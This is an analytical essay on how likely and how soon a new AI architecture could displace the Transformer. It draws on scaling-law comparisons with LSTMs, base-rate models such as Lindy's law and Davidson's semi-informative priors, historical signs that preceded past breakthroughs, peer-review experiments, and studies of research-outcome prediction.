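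They are much less reliable for predicting how large the gain will become. Suppose the LSTM's true exponent is 0.072 instead of 0.067, an error of about 7%. Then p falls from 0.28 to 0.23, and between 10¹⁷ and 10²³ FLOP the gain grows 23-fold instead of 48-fold. An equal error in the other direction makes it grow 100-fold. A 7% error in one exponent therefore roughly halves or doubles the forecast, even if both power laws hold perfectly over six orders of magnitude.

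These gains may not continue at larger scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic because the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. It also quotes OpenAI researcher Alex Paino as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. If a gain grows with computing power in small models, that is a reason to run a larger test, which is the only way to find out whether the growth continues.

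Forethought argues that a scale-dependent improvement becomes easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at current scales that the advantage would be hard to miss. By the same reasoning, a later discovery brings a larger and more abrupt jump, which would be awkward for safety researchers. An architecture that gives a 3x improvement today might give a 100x improvement if researchers first found it several years later, with several orders of magnitude more compute.

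### Was the LSTM a fair opponent?

The measured gain depends on how well the experimenters set up the older design. Gundlach and colleagues started from a strong LSTM recipe published in 2017, but it included dropout, which helps when data is scarce and hurts when it is plentiful. Turning dropout off cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, achieving the same improvement by scaling would take about eight times as much compute, which is more than the 6.28-fold gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer at small scale. The gap could change a great deal if another setting of similar importance is still wrong.

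An error like this matters most if it gets worse with size, because a setting that is equally bad at every scale would shift the LSTM's line without changing its slope. Gundlach and colleagues put equal effort into tuning the two designs, but kept the LSTM at one layer throughout. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might have improved the LSTM's scaling, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs.

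Earlier evidence is mixed. Among the work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers had a steeper exponent than LSTMs in speech models. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between several translation models, one of which combined LSTM and Transformer parts.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) challenges this more directly, finding that a redesigned LSTM reached a lower loss than a Transformer for the same training compute, and that its advantage grew with longer texts. Recurrent networks therefore don't have to scale badly. But the redesign dates from 2024 and is effectively a new architecture, so the result gives little reason to think that better settings could have fixed the poor scaling of the plain LSTM of 2017.

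By contrast, the paper probably understates the gain from mixture-of-experts layers, which it counts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute, one estimating a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 at 10²⁰. In the comments on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post presenting the paper, one reader used another study to estimate a factor of 3 for models that use one in eight of their experts at a time, and 6 for one in thirty-two. These estimates vary widely, but all exceed 2. If the gain does grow with scale, as the Transformer's does, mixture-of-experts is a second architecture on the broad list with that pattern.

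Two other readers of the same post disagreed about future progress. One thought it would be slow without more computing power, since two changes that depended on compute had produced 91% of the gains by 2025. The other replied that if two changes mattered so much, nobody could say what a third would do. The second reader has a point that a third change is hard to predict, but two cases are too few to show how likely one is.

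### Better data as a rival explanation

The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers held the data fixed, while developers in practice improved their data a great deal. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the progress in models and in data since 2019. The models went from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly published language model, and the data went from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended to far larger and more carefully filtered collections. Taken at face value, the results mean that most of the progress came from data.

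Byrnes reaches a less one-sided conclusion from nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about 600 times less to train. He roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient use of the hardware and 8 to better data. He stresses that he has no experience of training language models and did not check the numbers closely. He also finds it odd that Gundlach and colleagues explained nearly all of the earlier estimate while leaving out the advances that let models handle long texts.

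Gundlach thinks the way developers used their data mattered at least as much as its quality. GPT-2 was trained on the same text many times, whereas a modern developer would train once on a larger collection. He suspects that better data quality contributed a factor of 2 to 4 over the period, with the amount of data held fixed.

Part of the disagreement comes from different measures. Filtering training data to favour educational text can help a model answer exam questions without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages.

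## Estimating the chance of another breakthrough by a given date

The simplest forecast assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant average rate. Between 1986, when backpropagation became widely known, and 2026, the strict list has four breakthroughs and the broad list has ten, or 0.1 and 0.25 a year. These dates are for first publication, so the forecast doesn't include the time a design then takes to reach a frontier model.

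### A constant rate

To get from a yearly rate r to a probability, divide the next t years into n short intervals. The chance of no breakthrough in any one interval is about 1 − rt/n, so the chance of none at all is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), and the chance of at least one breakthrough is

P = 1 − e^(−rt)

Over three years, rt is 0.3 for the strict list and 0.75 for the broad one, which gives 26% and 53%.

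Small changes to the lists move these figures by a few points. Without diffusion, the strict estimate falls to 20%. Adding chain of thought to the broad list raises the broad estimate to 56%. Starting the count in 1989 would raise the strict estimate to 28%, but this slightly exaggerates the rate because a window that opens with a breakthrough is sure to contain at least one.

The small number of events causes much more uncertainty. Four breakthroughs in 40 years could easily come from a true rate well above or below 0.1 a year. If the rate were 0.034 a year, the chance of four or more breakthroughs in that time would be 5%, and if it were 0.23, the chance of four or fewer would be 5%. These rates can serve as limits, which put the three-year chance between 10% and 50%. For the broad list, the same method gives 33% to 72%. These ranges assume that the list is right and the rate is constant,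 and both assumptions are doubtful.

### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander's estimate ignores the rest of the record and uses only the time since the Transformer. It relies on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law after a 1964 anecdote about comedians' careers, according to Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*. In the form that matches Alexander's numbers, the chance of waiting more than another t years, after t₀ years without an event, is

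P(wait > t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Nine years have passed since the Transformer, so the chance of waiting more than three more years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, and the chance of a breakthrough within three years is 25%. The median wait is nine more years. There is a one in ten chance of waiting more than 81 years, and the average wait is infinite.

Alexander uses these figures in his Astral Codex Ten post to answer people who think that language models can't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Many of them conclude that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander replies that a paradigm as important as the Transformer has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, and one as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has the same chance of arriving within about five. Many people expect language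 models alone to lead to AGI in roughly the same time.

| Estimate | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, strict list | 10% | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| Constant rate, broad list | 22% | 53% | 71% | 92% |
| Lindy's law, nine years since the Transformer | 10% | 25% | 36% | 53% |

Lindy's law may look like the opposite of a constant rate, but Ord shows that it follows from a constant rate of unknown size. Suppose the true rate k is equally likely to be anything between 0 and some maximum K. The chance of no event by time t is then the average of e^(−kt) over all those possible rates:

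S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

Once Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt). Dividing S(t₀ + t) by S(t₀) cancels K and leaves t₀/(t₀ + t). The expected wait grows even if nothing about the world changes, because each year without an event is evidence that k is low. After t₀ years without an event, the estimated rate is about 1/t₀. After nine years it is 0.11 a year, almost the same as the strict list's 0.1.

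This agreement is mostly luck. If chain of thought counted as the last breakthrough, t₀ would be two years and the chance within three years would be 60%. The estimate depends heavily on that one date and ignores the rest of the record. The same reasoning can be applied to the whole record. After n events in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (T/(T + t))ⁿ⁺¹. Setting n = 0 and T = 9 gives Alexander's 25%. Using all 40 years gives 30% for the strict list and 55% for the broad one, slightly above the constant-rate figures because the starting assumption allows for high rates.

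Another justification for Lindy's law comes from the physicist Richard Gott. If we observe something at a random moment in its life, we are as likely to be in the first half as in the second, so there is an even chance that its future will be longer than its past. Gott has applied this to Broadway plays and the reigns of world leaders, with considerable success according to Ord. Caves, in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that the argument contains "a grain of truth" but denies it the universal predictive power Gott claims.

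For architectures, the weak point is the assumption that the forecaster is asking at a random moment in the wait. Far more people are asking about the Transformer's successor in 2026 than asked in 2018. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* made a similar point about AGI. If the number of people asking grows exponentially, most of them ask near the end of the wait, and the median time left is the time it takes their number to double. At 11% growth a year, that is 6.6 years instead of nine. But this still treats the forecaster as a random draw from everyone who ever asks, which is hard to defend when the question becomes popular for reasons unrelated to how close the breakthrough is.

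Ord also identifies conditions under which the law breaks down. It holds only if the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero, so anyone who is sure that machine learning will keep producing new architectures at some minimum rate should reject the very long waits. A rate that rises over time also shortens the wait. If it rises in proportion to the time since 2017, the chance of a breakthrough within three years is 1 − (9/12)², or 44%, and the median wait is 3.7 years. If it grows exponentially, the effect disappears. This is a serious problem for Alexander's estimate, because the amount of AI research has grown roughly exponentially.

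### A rate per unit of research

Alexander acknowledges this growth. He argues that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait because AI research has grown unusually fast and AI itself will soon contribute to the research. He does not calculate how much shorter the wait should be.

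In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) offers a way to estimate the chance of a breakthrough by a given date. He tried to estimate when AGI would arrive from little more than the fact that researchers had not yet built it. He treated their work as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success.

The classic formula for such a case is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures. Counting each year from 1956 as a trial gives 64 failures by 2020, a 1 in 66 chance for the next year, and a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He replaces it with

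chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success that a sensible person would have given the first trial, and a larger v makes each failure reduce that chance less. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), N is 100 and the first 100 trials fail. The chance of success on the next trial then falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 if v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if v is 10. Davidson's central choices, N = 300 and v = 1, give a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

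He then redefines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. This rests on a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects today's researchers. If φ is below 1, technology can advance at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. Economists have observed this pattern in many fields during the twentieth century, and it is the main evidence that ideas get harder to find. The definition of a trial accounts for this, because each 1% increase requires more work than the one before.

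If research grows at a constant percentage rate, the number of trials per year is also constant, so counting years gives the same estimate as counting research. The two methods give different estimates only when growth changes or is unusual for a research field. Davidson used data on American research to set typical growth at 4.3% a year, and twenty years of published papers to set growth in AI at about 11%. Using the faster rate raised his estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

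One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a copy of the Epoch AI explainer on another forum, called the method useless because there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. The complaint is fair for AGI, because the result depends heavily on N and there is no past case to check it against. It matters less for architectures, because past breakthroughs can supply the rate directly.

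Suppose that AI research has grown by 11% a year since 1986. The accumulated total then doubles every 6.6 years, or about six times in 40 years. Four breakthroughs in that time would be a rate of 0.66 per doubling, and ten would be a rate of 1.66. The chance of another breakthrough in the next three years depends on how many doublings those years contain.

| Growth of research | Doublings in three years | Strict list | Broad list |
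|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.13 | 8% | 19% |
| 11% a year, as before | 0.45 | 26% | 53% |
| 21% a year | 0.83 | 42% | 75% |
| Output triples at once, then grows 11% a year | 1.07 | 51% | 83% |
| Output rises tenfold at once, then grows 11% a year | 2.23 | 77% | 98% |

The last two rows represent cases where AI systems take over much of the research. A tenfold increase in output does not make breakthroughs ten times as frequent, because the new work adds to a large accumulated total and each doubling of that total takes more work than the last. The calculation also assumes that the extra output helps find architectures. If AI mostly writes code and runs experiments while computing power or human judgement limits progress, the effective increase could be much smaller.

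The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that ideas get harder to find. If every researcher-year instead had the same chance of producing a breakthrough, the three-year chance would be 78% for the strict list and 98% for the broad one, even at the old growth rate. But at 11% growth, about 59% of all the research since 1986 took place after July 2018, so about six of the ten entries on the broad list should date from then, and none do. Delays in recognising new designs may explain part of this large shortfall.

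Ideas could also be getting harder to find faster than Davidson's definition allows. At 0.66 strict breakthroughs per doubling of accumulated research, each one requires that research to grow about 2.8-fold. If the next one requires twice as many doublings, the chance of it happening within three years at 11% annual growth is 14%. Four events in forty years are too few to distinguish this possibility from the main estimate.

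### Clustering

The broad list is hard to reconcile with a constant rate. Eight of its ten dates fall in the six years from 2013 to 2018, when a rate of 0.25 a year would predict 1.5. Random dates usually form some cluster, so a fair test has to consider every six-year window. If ten events fell at random across 40 years, the chance that some six-year window would contain at least eight of them is about 1 in 3,000.

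The strict list doesn't show that breakthroughs cluster. Two of its four dates, those of diffusion and the Transformer, are close together, but four dates chosen at random from a 40-year period would include a pair less than six years apart 91% of the time.

The entries in the broad list cluster partly because they build on each other and because several had common causes. After AlexNet, researchers had fast graphics chips, large datasets and a reason to think neural networks would work, and companies started to invest heavily. Ten entries may therefore represent only two or three independent bursts of progress.

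Clustering lowers the chance of at least one breakthrough even when the average rate stays the same, because more of the expected breakthroughs arrive together. Suppose every year belongs either to a busy period, with eight breakthroughs in six years, or to a quiet one, with two in 34. The three-year chance is 98% in a busy period and 16% in a quiet one. If the next three years have a 15% chance of falling in a busy period, which is the historical share, the overall chance is

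0.15 × 98% + 0.85 × 16% = 28%

That is about half the 53% from a constant rate. But the result depends on the 15% chance of a busy period, which should arguably be higher in 2026 because of the money and researchers that have entered the field. A 50% chance would raise the estimate to 57%. The broad list therefore mainly shows that the forecaster has to judge whether current conditions resemble 2014 or 2005.

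### Breakthroughs that nobody has recognised yet

The apparent slowdown since 2018 may be partly because recent architectures have had little time to qualify for either list. A list made by the same rules in 2018 would probably have left out diffusion, which was already three years old.

The strict list's estimate can be roughly corrected for the delay between a design's publication and its first wide use. That delay was seven years for convolution (in reading cheques), 18 for the LSTM, seven for diffusion, and three for the Transformer if GPT-3 marks the date. The average is 8.75 years, so the 40-year record effectively covers only about 31 years. This raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.128 breakthroughs a year and the chance of another within three years from 26% to 32%. The same correction raises the broad list's estimate from 53% to 62%. The correction is probably too small, because the delays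 come only from designs that have already succeeded, and a recent design that will take 30 years to catch on would not be among them yet.

At the corrected rate, about 1.1 breakthroughs (0.128 × 8.75) are expected to have been published but not yet recognised. The chance that at least one exists is about two in three. The last breakthrough may therefore be much more recent than nine years ago, which would also change the estimate from Lindy's law. A forecaster trying to predict when a new architecture will take over might do better to look through existing papers than to wait for a new one.

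### How often developers try

A new design takes over only if someone tests it seriously against the old one, and none of these estimates account for how often that happens. Jerry Tworek, who spent seven years as a researcher at OpenAI, said in 2026 that the company had seriously tried to replace the architecture only three or four times in that period. That is about one attempt every two years at a leading laboratory.

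Researchers have made so few attempts to replace the Transformer that its long dominance is weaker evidence that another breakthrough is unlikely. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, four in a row would still fail 41% of the time. The Transformer may have lasted partly because few people have tried to replace it, in which case the number of AI researchers overstates how much work goes into finding a replacement.

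Tworek gives reasons for this in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. In his view, the industry committed to the Transformer six years ago and has been scaling it up ever since, and high pay discourages researchers from risking their jobs on unusual ideas. He has a commercial interest in this view. His new company is working on architectures meant to scale better than Transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The count may still be right, but other researchers might have counted differently because "seriously" is open to judgement.

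Davidson's formula can turn the number of attempts into a forecast, although the inputs are mostly guesses. Suppose a sensible person would have given the first attempt a 1 in 10 chance. After four failures, with v = 1, the next attempt has a 1 in 14 chance. A single laboratory that tries every two years then has about a 10% chance of success within three years. With five laboratories trying independently, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 41%, and doubling their attempts would raise it to 66%.

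Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate the chance of a breakthrough. Laboratories read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they may try similar ideas and fail for similar reasons. The number of serious attempts could also change faster than the number of researchers, because it depends on decisions by a few companies. A forecaster who learned that several of these companies had started large projects to replace the Transformer should raise the estimate, whatever the 40-year average is.

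### Trends that already contain breakthroughs

Forecasters who extend a trend in AI capabilities and then add extra progress for the chance of a new architecture often count the effect of breakthroughs twice, because past breakthroughs helped produce the trend.

Suppose an index of capabilities rose by 100 points in ten years, with 80 from steady improvement and 20 from one new architecture. Extending the trend gives another 100 points over the next ten years. That forecast already includes one breakthrough per decade, which is the strict list's rate, so adding 20 points for a new architecture would count it twice. A higher forecast is justified only if breakthroughs are expected more often than in the past. If faster research doubled the expected number to two, the forecast would be 120.

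The rate is still useful for estimating the uncertainty around the trend. If breakthroughs average one per decade, the chance of none in a given decade is 37%, of exactly one 37%, and of two or more 26%. The index would rise by 80 points with none, 100 with one, and at least 120 with two or more.

Alexander makes a stronger version of the argument. He thinks new paradigms have mattered mainly because they let scaling continue after an old paradigm stopped turning extra computing power into better results. As long as language models keep improving, he expects the leading labs to avoid risky alternatives. If progress stalled, he thinks they would spend a few months testing existing proposals, and then progress would resume where it left off, at the same rate. If he is right, extending the current trend is the best forecast whether or not language models can reach AGI.

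The Transformer doesn't fit this account very well, because it overtook translation systems that were still improving. Forethought points out that an architecture found later can bring a larger jump, which is another reason to doubt that progress would continue at the old rate.

The amount of double counting depends on when the trend starts. A trend in training efficiency since 2012 includes the arrival of the Transformer. METR's trend in time horizons starts in 2019, after every date on both lists, so it includes the benefits of scaling up the Transformer but not the switch to it. A new architecture could therefore push progress above METR's trend even if breakthroughs came no more often than before.

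## Checking which signs preceded past breakthroughs

Base rates treat most years alike. A forecaster who follows research closely might do better by watching for signs that a particular design is about to take over. Six seem plausible:

- a well-known bottleneck, with a partial fix already published
- several groups reaching the same idea at about the same time
- an advantage that grows with scale in small experiments
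- a good fit with available hardware
- quick replication, and spread to a second field
- movement of staff and money, or leaks from companies

Anyone who knows which design became dominant can find warning signs in its past. One safeguard is to count a sign only if there is evidence of it from before the design became dominant, and to measure the lead time from the date of that evidence. This doesn't completely remove hindsight bias, because someone who knows which design won also knows which documents to look for.

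The lead times below end in 2013 for convolution (in photographs), 2015 for the LSTM (in speech), May 2020 for the Transformer (when GPT-3 appeared) and 2022 for diffusion (when image generators reached the public).

### The signs in four past cases

All four cases had a known bottleneck. In computer vision, people still hand-designed the features that recognition systems looked for. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) called learning good features automatically a major question for machine learning, and presented convolutional networks as a way to do it. Recurrent networks struggled with long gaps between an input and the output that depends on it. *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) noted that several recent papers at the same conference, NIPS (now NeurIPS), had proposed other solutions. Translation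 models had used attention since 2014, and by 2016 Parikh and colleagues had dropped recurrence for a simpler task. Adversarial networks were hard to train and could get stuck producing a narrow range of images, and in 2019 a method based on score matching offered a way to avoid these problems.

The Transformer is the clearest case of several groups converging, with three papers on self-attention in 2016 and early 2017. Diffusion is a partial case, because its two papers were independent but four years apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023), Yang Song worked out how to generate images with score matching without knowing about the 2015 diffusion paper. For convolution, groups in Switzerland and Toronto both trained large networks on graphics chips in 2011 and 2012, using an idea that was already two decades old. The LSTM had no such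 convergence. About fifteen years after the 1997 paper, *Deep Learning 2012*, a post on a machine learning blog, was still highlighting a different way to train recurrent networks to handle long-range dependencies.

Evidence of an advantage that grows with scale is rare. For convolution, the closest example is a slide in *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (2009), where LeCun warned that supervised convolutional networks "don't work with few labeled samples". He presented this as a problem, but it also suggested that they might do much better with more labels. For the Transformer, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a comparison with LSTMs across model sizes in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. The main diffusion papers of 2015 and 2020 did not show a growing lead over adversarial networks as models got larger. The advantage may still have existed where nobody measured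 it. The small experiments that later revealed the Transformer's faster improvement with scale would have been affordable in 2017.

The fourth sign is that an idea suits the available hardware and software. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins for this reason and not because it is better than the alternatives. Convolution suited graphics chips by 2010, when researchers reported that it ran about a hundred times faster on them. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, a polemic about who deserves credit for deep learning, traces neural networks on graphics chips back to 2004. It also argues that a 2010 record on handwritten digits owed more to hardware than to new algorithms. The Transformer suited the same chips far better than the step-by-step LSTM did. Diffusion ran on ordinary chips but was very slow until December 2021,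 when latent diffusion reduced the computation it needed.

If Hooker is right, hardware fit is a better predictor of which design will win than of which design is best. Current chips may also favour the Transformer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for it could lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. A new design that uses the same operations as the Transformer probably has an advantage over one that needs a new kind of chip.

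Many people were already trying to reproduce the Transformer's results when the paper was under review, according to one of the three reviews that NIPS (2017) published with it. Diffusion spread quickly after the improved version of June 2020, and by September two speech generators, WaveGrad and DiffWave, used it. Convolution was also applied to a second task early, but the field took another twenty years to switch to it. Slides by LeCun (2013) date convolutional face detection to 1993.

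Hiring and investment mostly followed the breakthroughs. Google bought the startup founded by AlexNet's three creators in March 2013, when vision researchers were already switching to neural networks. But Microsoft announced a billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in July 2019, ten months before GPT-3, though OpenAI was then working on much more than language models. Big companies noticed diffusion models only after 2020, and OpenAI published its own diffusion results in May 2021. Leaks played no obvious part in any of the four cases.

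In the table, the lead time follows each score, with the year of the evidence in brackets. "No" means there is no clear evidence from before the design became dominant.

| Sign | Convolution | LSTM | Transformer | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with a partial fix | Yes, 3 years (2010) | Yes, 19 years (1996) | Yes, 4 years (2016) | Yes, 3 years (2019) |
| Several groups, same idea | Partly, 2 years (2011) | No | Yes, 4 years (2016) | Partly, 3 years (2019) |
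| Advantage grows with scale | Partly, 4 years (2009) | No | Yes, 4 months (2020) | No |
| Hardware fit | Yes, 3 years (2010) | No | Yes, 3 years (2017) | Partly, under a year (2021) |
| Quick replication and spread | Partly, 20 years (1993) | No | Yes, 3 years (2017) | Yes, under 2 years (2020) |
| Staff, money or leaks | No | No | Partly, 10 months (2019) | Partly, about a year (2021) |

Only the bottleneck sign has a clear yes in every column, but its lead time ranges from 3 to 19 years, so it helps little with timing. The Transformer's column looks impressive partly because of the date chosen for when it became dominant. If that date were 2018, with BERT, each lead time would be about two years shorter, and the evidence on scale would come too late to count.

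Replication looks more useful as a sign when measured from the first convincing result instead of the first publication. Most entries in the ImageNet contest used convolution within a year of AlexNet. The LSTM set a speech record in 2013 and reached mainstream translation research in 2014. By this measure, all four designs spread quickly, one to three years before they became dominant. That is short notice, but it is more consistent than anything in the table. This comparison doesn't cover how often the same signs accompany designs that fail.

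### How experts received the ideas

The story that experts rejected the LSTM is partly true. Schmidhuber has said that sceptical reviewers held up the journal paper, which he and Hochreiter submitted in 1995 and rewrote over two years. This is one side's account, given long after the method had succeeded. NIPS accepted a shorter paper in 1996. The work's reliance on artificial tasks also gave reviewers some reason for doubt.

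Computer vision researchers resisted convolution for longer. In early 2012, months before AlexNet, LeCun withdrew a paper from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, after poor reviews. The paper described a convolutional network that labelled every part of a 320 by 240 image in under a second on an ordinary processor. ICML, a machine learning conference, accepted the work that year. A few years later, papers that didn't compare their method against a convolutional network had trouble getting into CVPR. Some of the earlier scepticism was fair, though. LeCun himself had said that these networks needed more labelled examples than were available for many tasks.

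The Transformer got through peer review much more easily. The first NIPS reviewer called the paper "a clear accept" and expected it to affect language processing "almost instantly", but thought the achievement lay in combining techniques, none of which was strikingly new. This reviewer had also spent a lot of time reimplementing the model and found that the learning-rate schedule really mattered. The second reviewer put the improvement at about 1 BLEU, asked for significance tests and wanted separate results on long sentences, where the paper's argument implied that attention should help most. The third wrote a short, favourable review. None of the three discussed uses outside language or the effect of far more computing power.

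Huszar's *Unsupervised Learning by Inverting Diffusion Processes* (July 2015) named the diffusion paper by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues as one of his favourites at that year's ICML. But Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine that he didn't think people had found it exciting at the time. By March 2026, Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2015 Paper* (2026) ranked it third among papers from that conference.

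Huszar noticed diffusion seven years before it reached the public, but noticing an idea is much easier than knowing that it will succeed. A reader who picks a few favourites at every major conference will have dozens within a few years, and most will come to nothing. Even Jonathan Ho, who led the 2020 work on diffusion models, told Quanta Magazine, "I'm not going to pretend I saw all this coming." The first reviewer of the Transformer paper made a correct forecast for language processing, but by then the Transformer had already set a translation record.

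### What peer review can pick out

Anecdotes about single papers can't show how good reviewers are in general. NIPS tested this in 2014 by sending about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43 (26%). Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

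To see where the disagreement came from, they broke each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = f + b + ε

Here f is the part of the paper's score that all its reviewers share, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. After correcting for generosity, personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores (1.27/(1.28 + 1.27)).

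Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores with citations, using the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' answers to a separate question, about whether a paper might have a major impact, correlated slightly better, at 0.16, but that explains under 3% of the variation. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers are easier both to review and to use.

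Scores tracked citations better among rejected papers. Of 1,264 rejections, Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 that had appeared elsewhere, and for these the correlation between score and citations was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. Part of the difference in correlation could arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. But the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones, so the committees clearly missed at least one important paper.

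NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the two committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted papers at random. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun.

The results for the top papers matter most to someone looking for breakthroughs. One committee in each pair selected 29 papers in total for special presentations and the other selected 25, but they agreed on only 3. By chance they would have agreed on about 29 × 25/882, or 0.8, so the committees shared some judgement, but not much. Authors were also unreliable judges of their own papers. They typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance when the true rate was about 26%, and co-authors disagreed about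 which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time.

### Papers that researchers recognise late

Diffusion's slow start has many parallels in other fields. Researchers who study citations call a paper that attracts little attention for years and then a great deal a "sleeping beauty". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured the pattern across 22 million papers. Their score draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its peak year, and adds up how far the actual citations fall below that line:

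B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line, and the sum runs up to the peak. Suppose a paper receives 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 citations in successive years. It follows the line exactly, so B is 0. A paper with 0, 1, 1, 1 and 20 citations has a B of 4 + 9 + 14 = 27.

A 1951 physics paper that was little noticed until 1994 scored 1,722 for delayed recognition. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers while keeping their order in time, the highest score was only 30, so chance does not explain the extreme cases. They also found no natural dividing line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. The most extreme cases often became important outside their original discipline.

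So it is unwise to dismiss an architecture because nobody used it in its first few years. But the score can't identify a sleeping beauty in advance, because it depends on the peak. In its fourth year, the second paper in the example looks the same as one that nobody will ever cite much.

Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, summarises earlier work showing that for papers with almost no citations, the chance of a later revival falls steeply as the quiet period gets longer. The length of the wait matters less for papers that keep attracting a little attention. A forecaster searching old papers for the next architecture should therefore probably prefer ideas that a few people have kept working on.

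### Predicting results before anyone runs the experiment

Several recent studies have tested foresight more directly, by asking people or language models to judge ideas before seeing the results. This is difficult partly because an idea can look better on paper than it turns out to be. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out ideas they had been assigned, written either by other experts or by a language model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that reviewers' overall scores then fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. Before the experiments, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards the model's ideas scored lower, at 4.13 against 4.78, though that difference was not statistically significant.

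In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of which of two ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers in language processing, assigned five to each topic and took a majority vote on each of 45 difficult pairs. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and given a tool for finding related papers was right on 29 (64.4%).

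The comparison covered only 45 pairs, so the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, and they may still have some foresight. The trained system's result is firmer, because the system also got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs. It got 63.6% right on unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training. Models without the special training did about as well as chance.

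Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, the model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The ideas in their main test come from the same years as the training examples, so it is not quite a forecast, but they report that the skill carried over to a separate set of later results.

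An accuracy of 77% is useful for choosing between two experiments but much less useful for finding a breakthrough. Suppose one proposal in a thousand will displace the leading architecture, and the model has a 77% chance of ranking it above each of the others. On average, about 230 of the other 999 would still rank above it.

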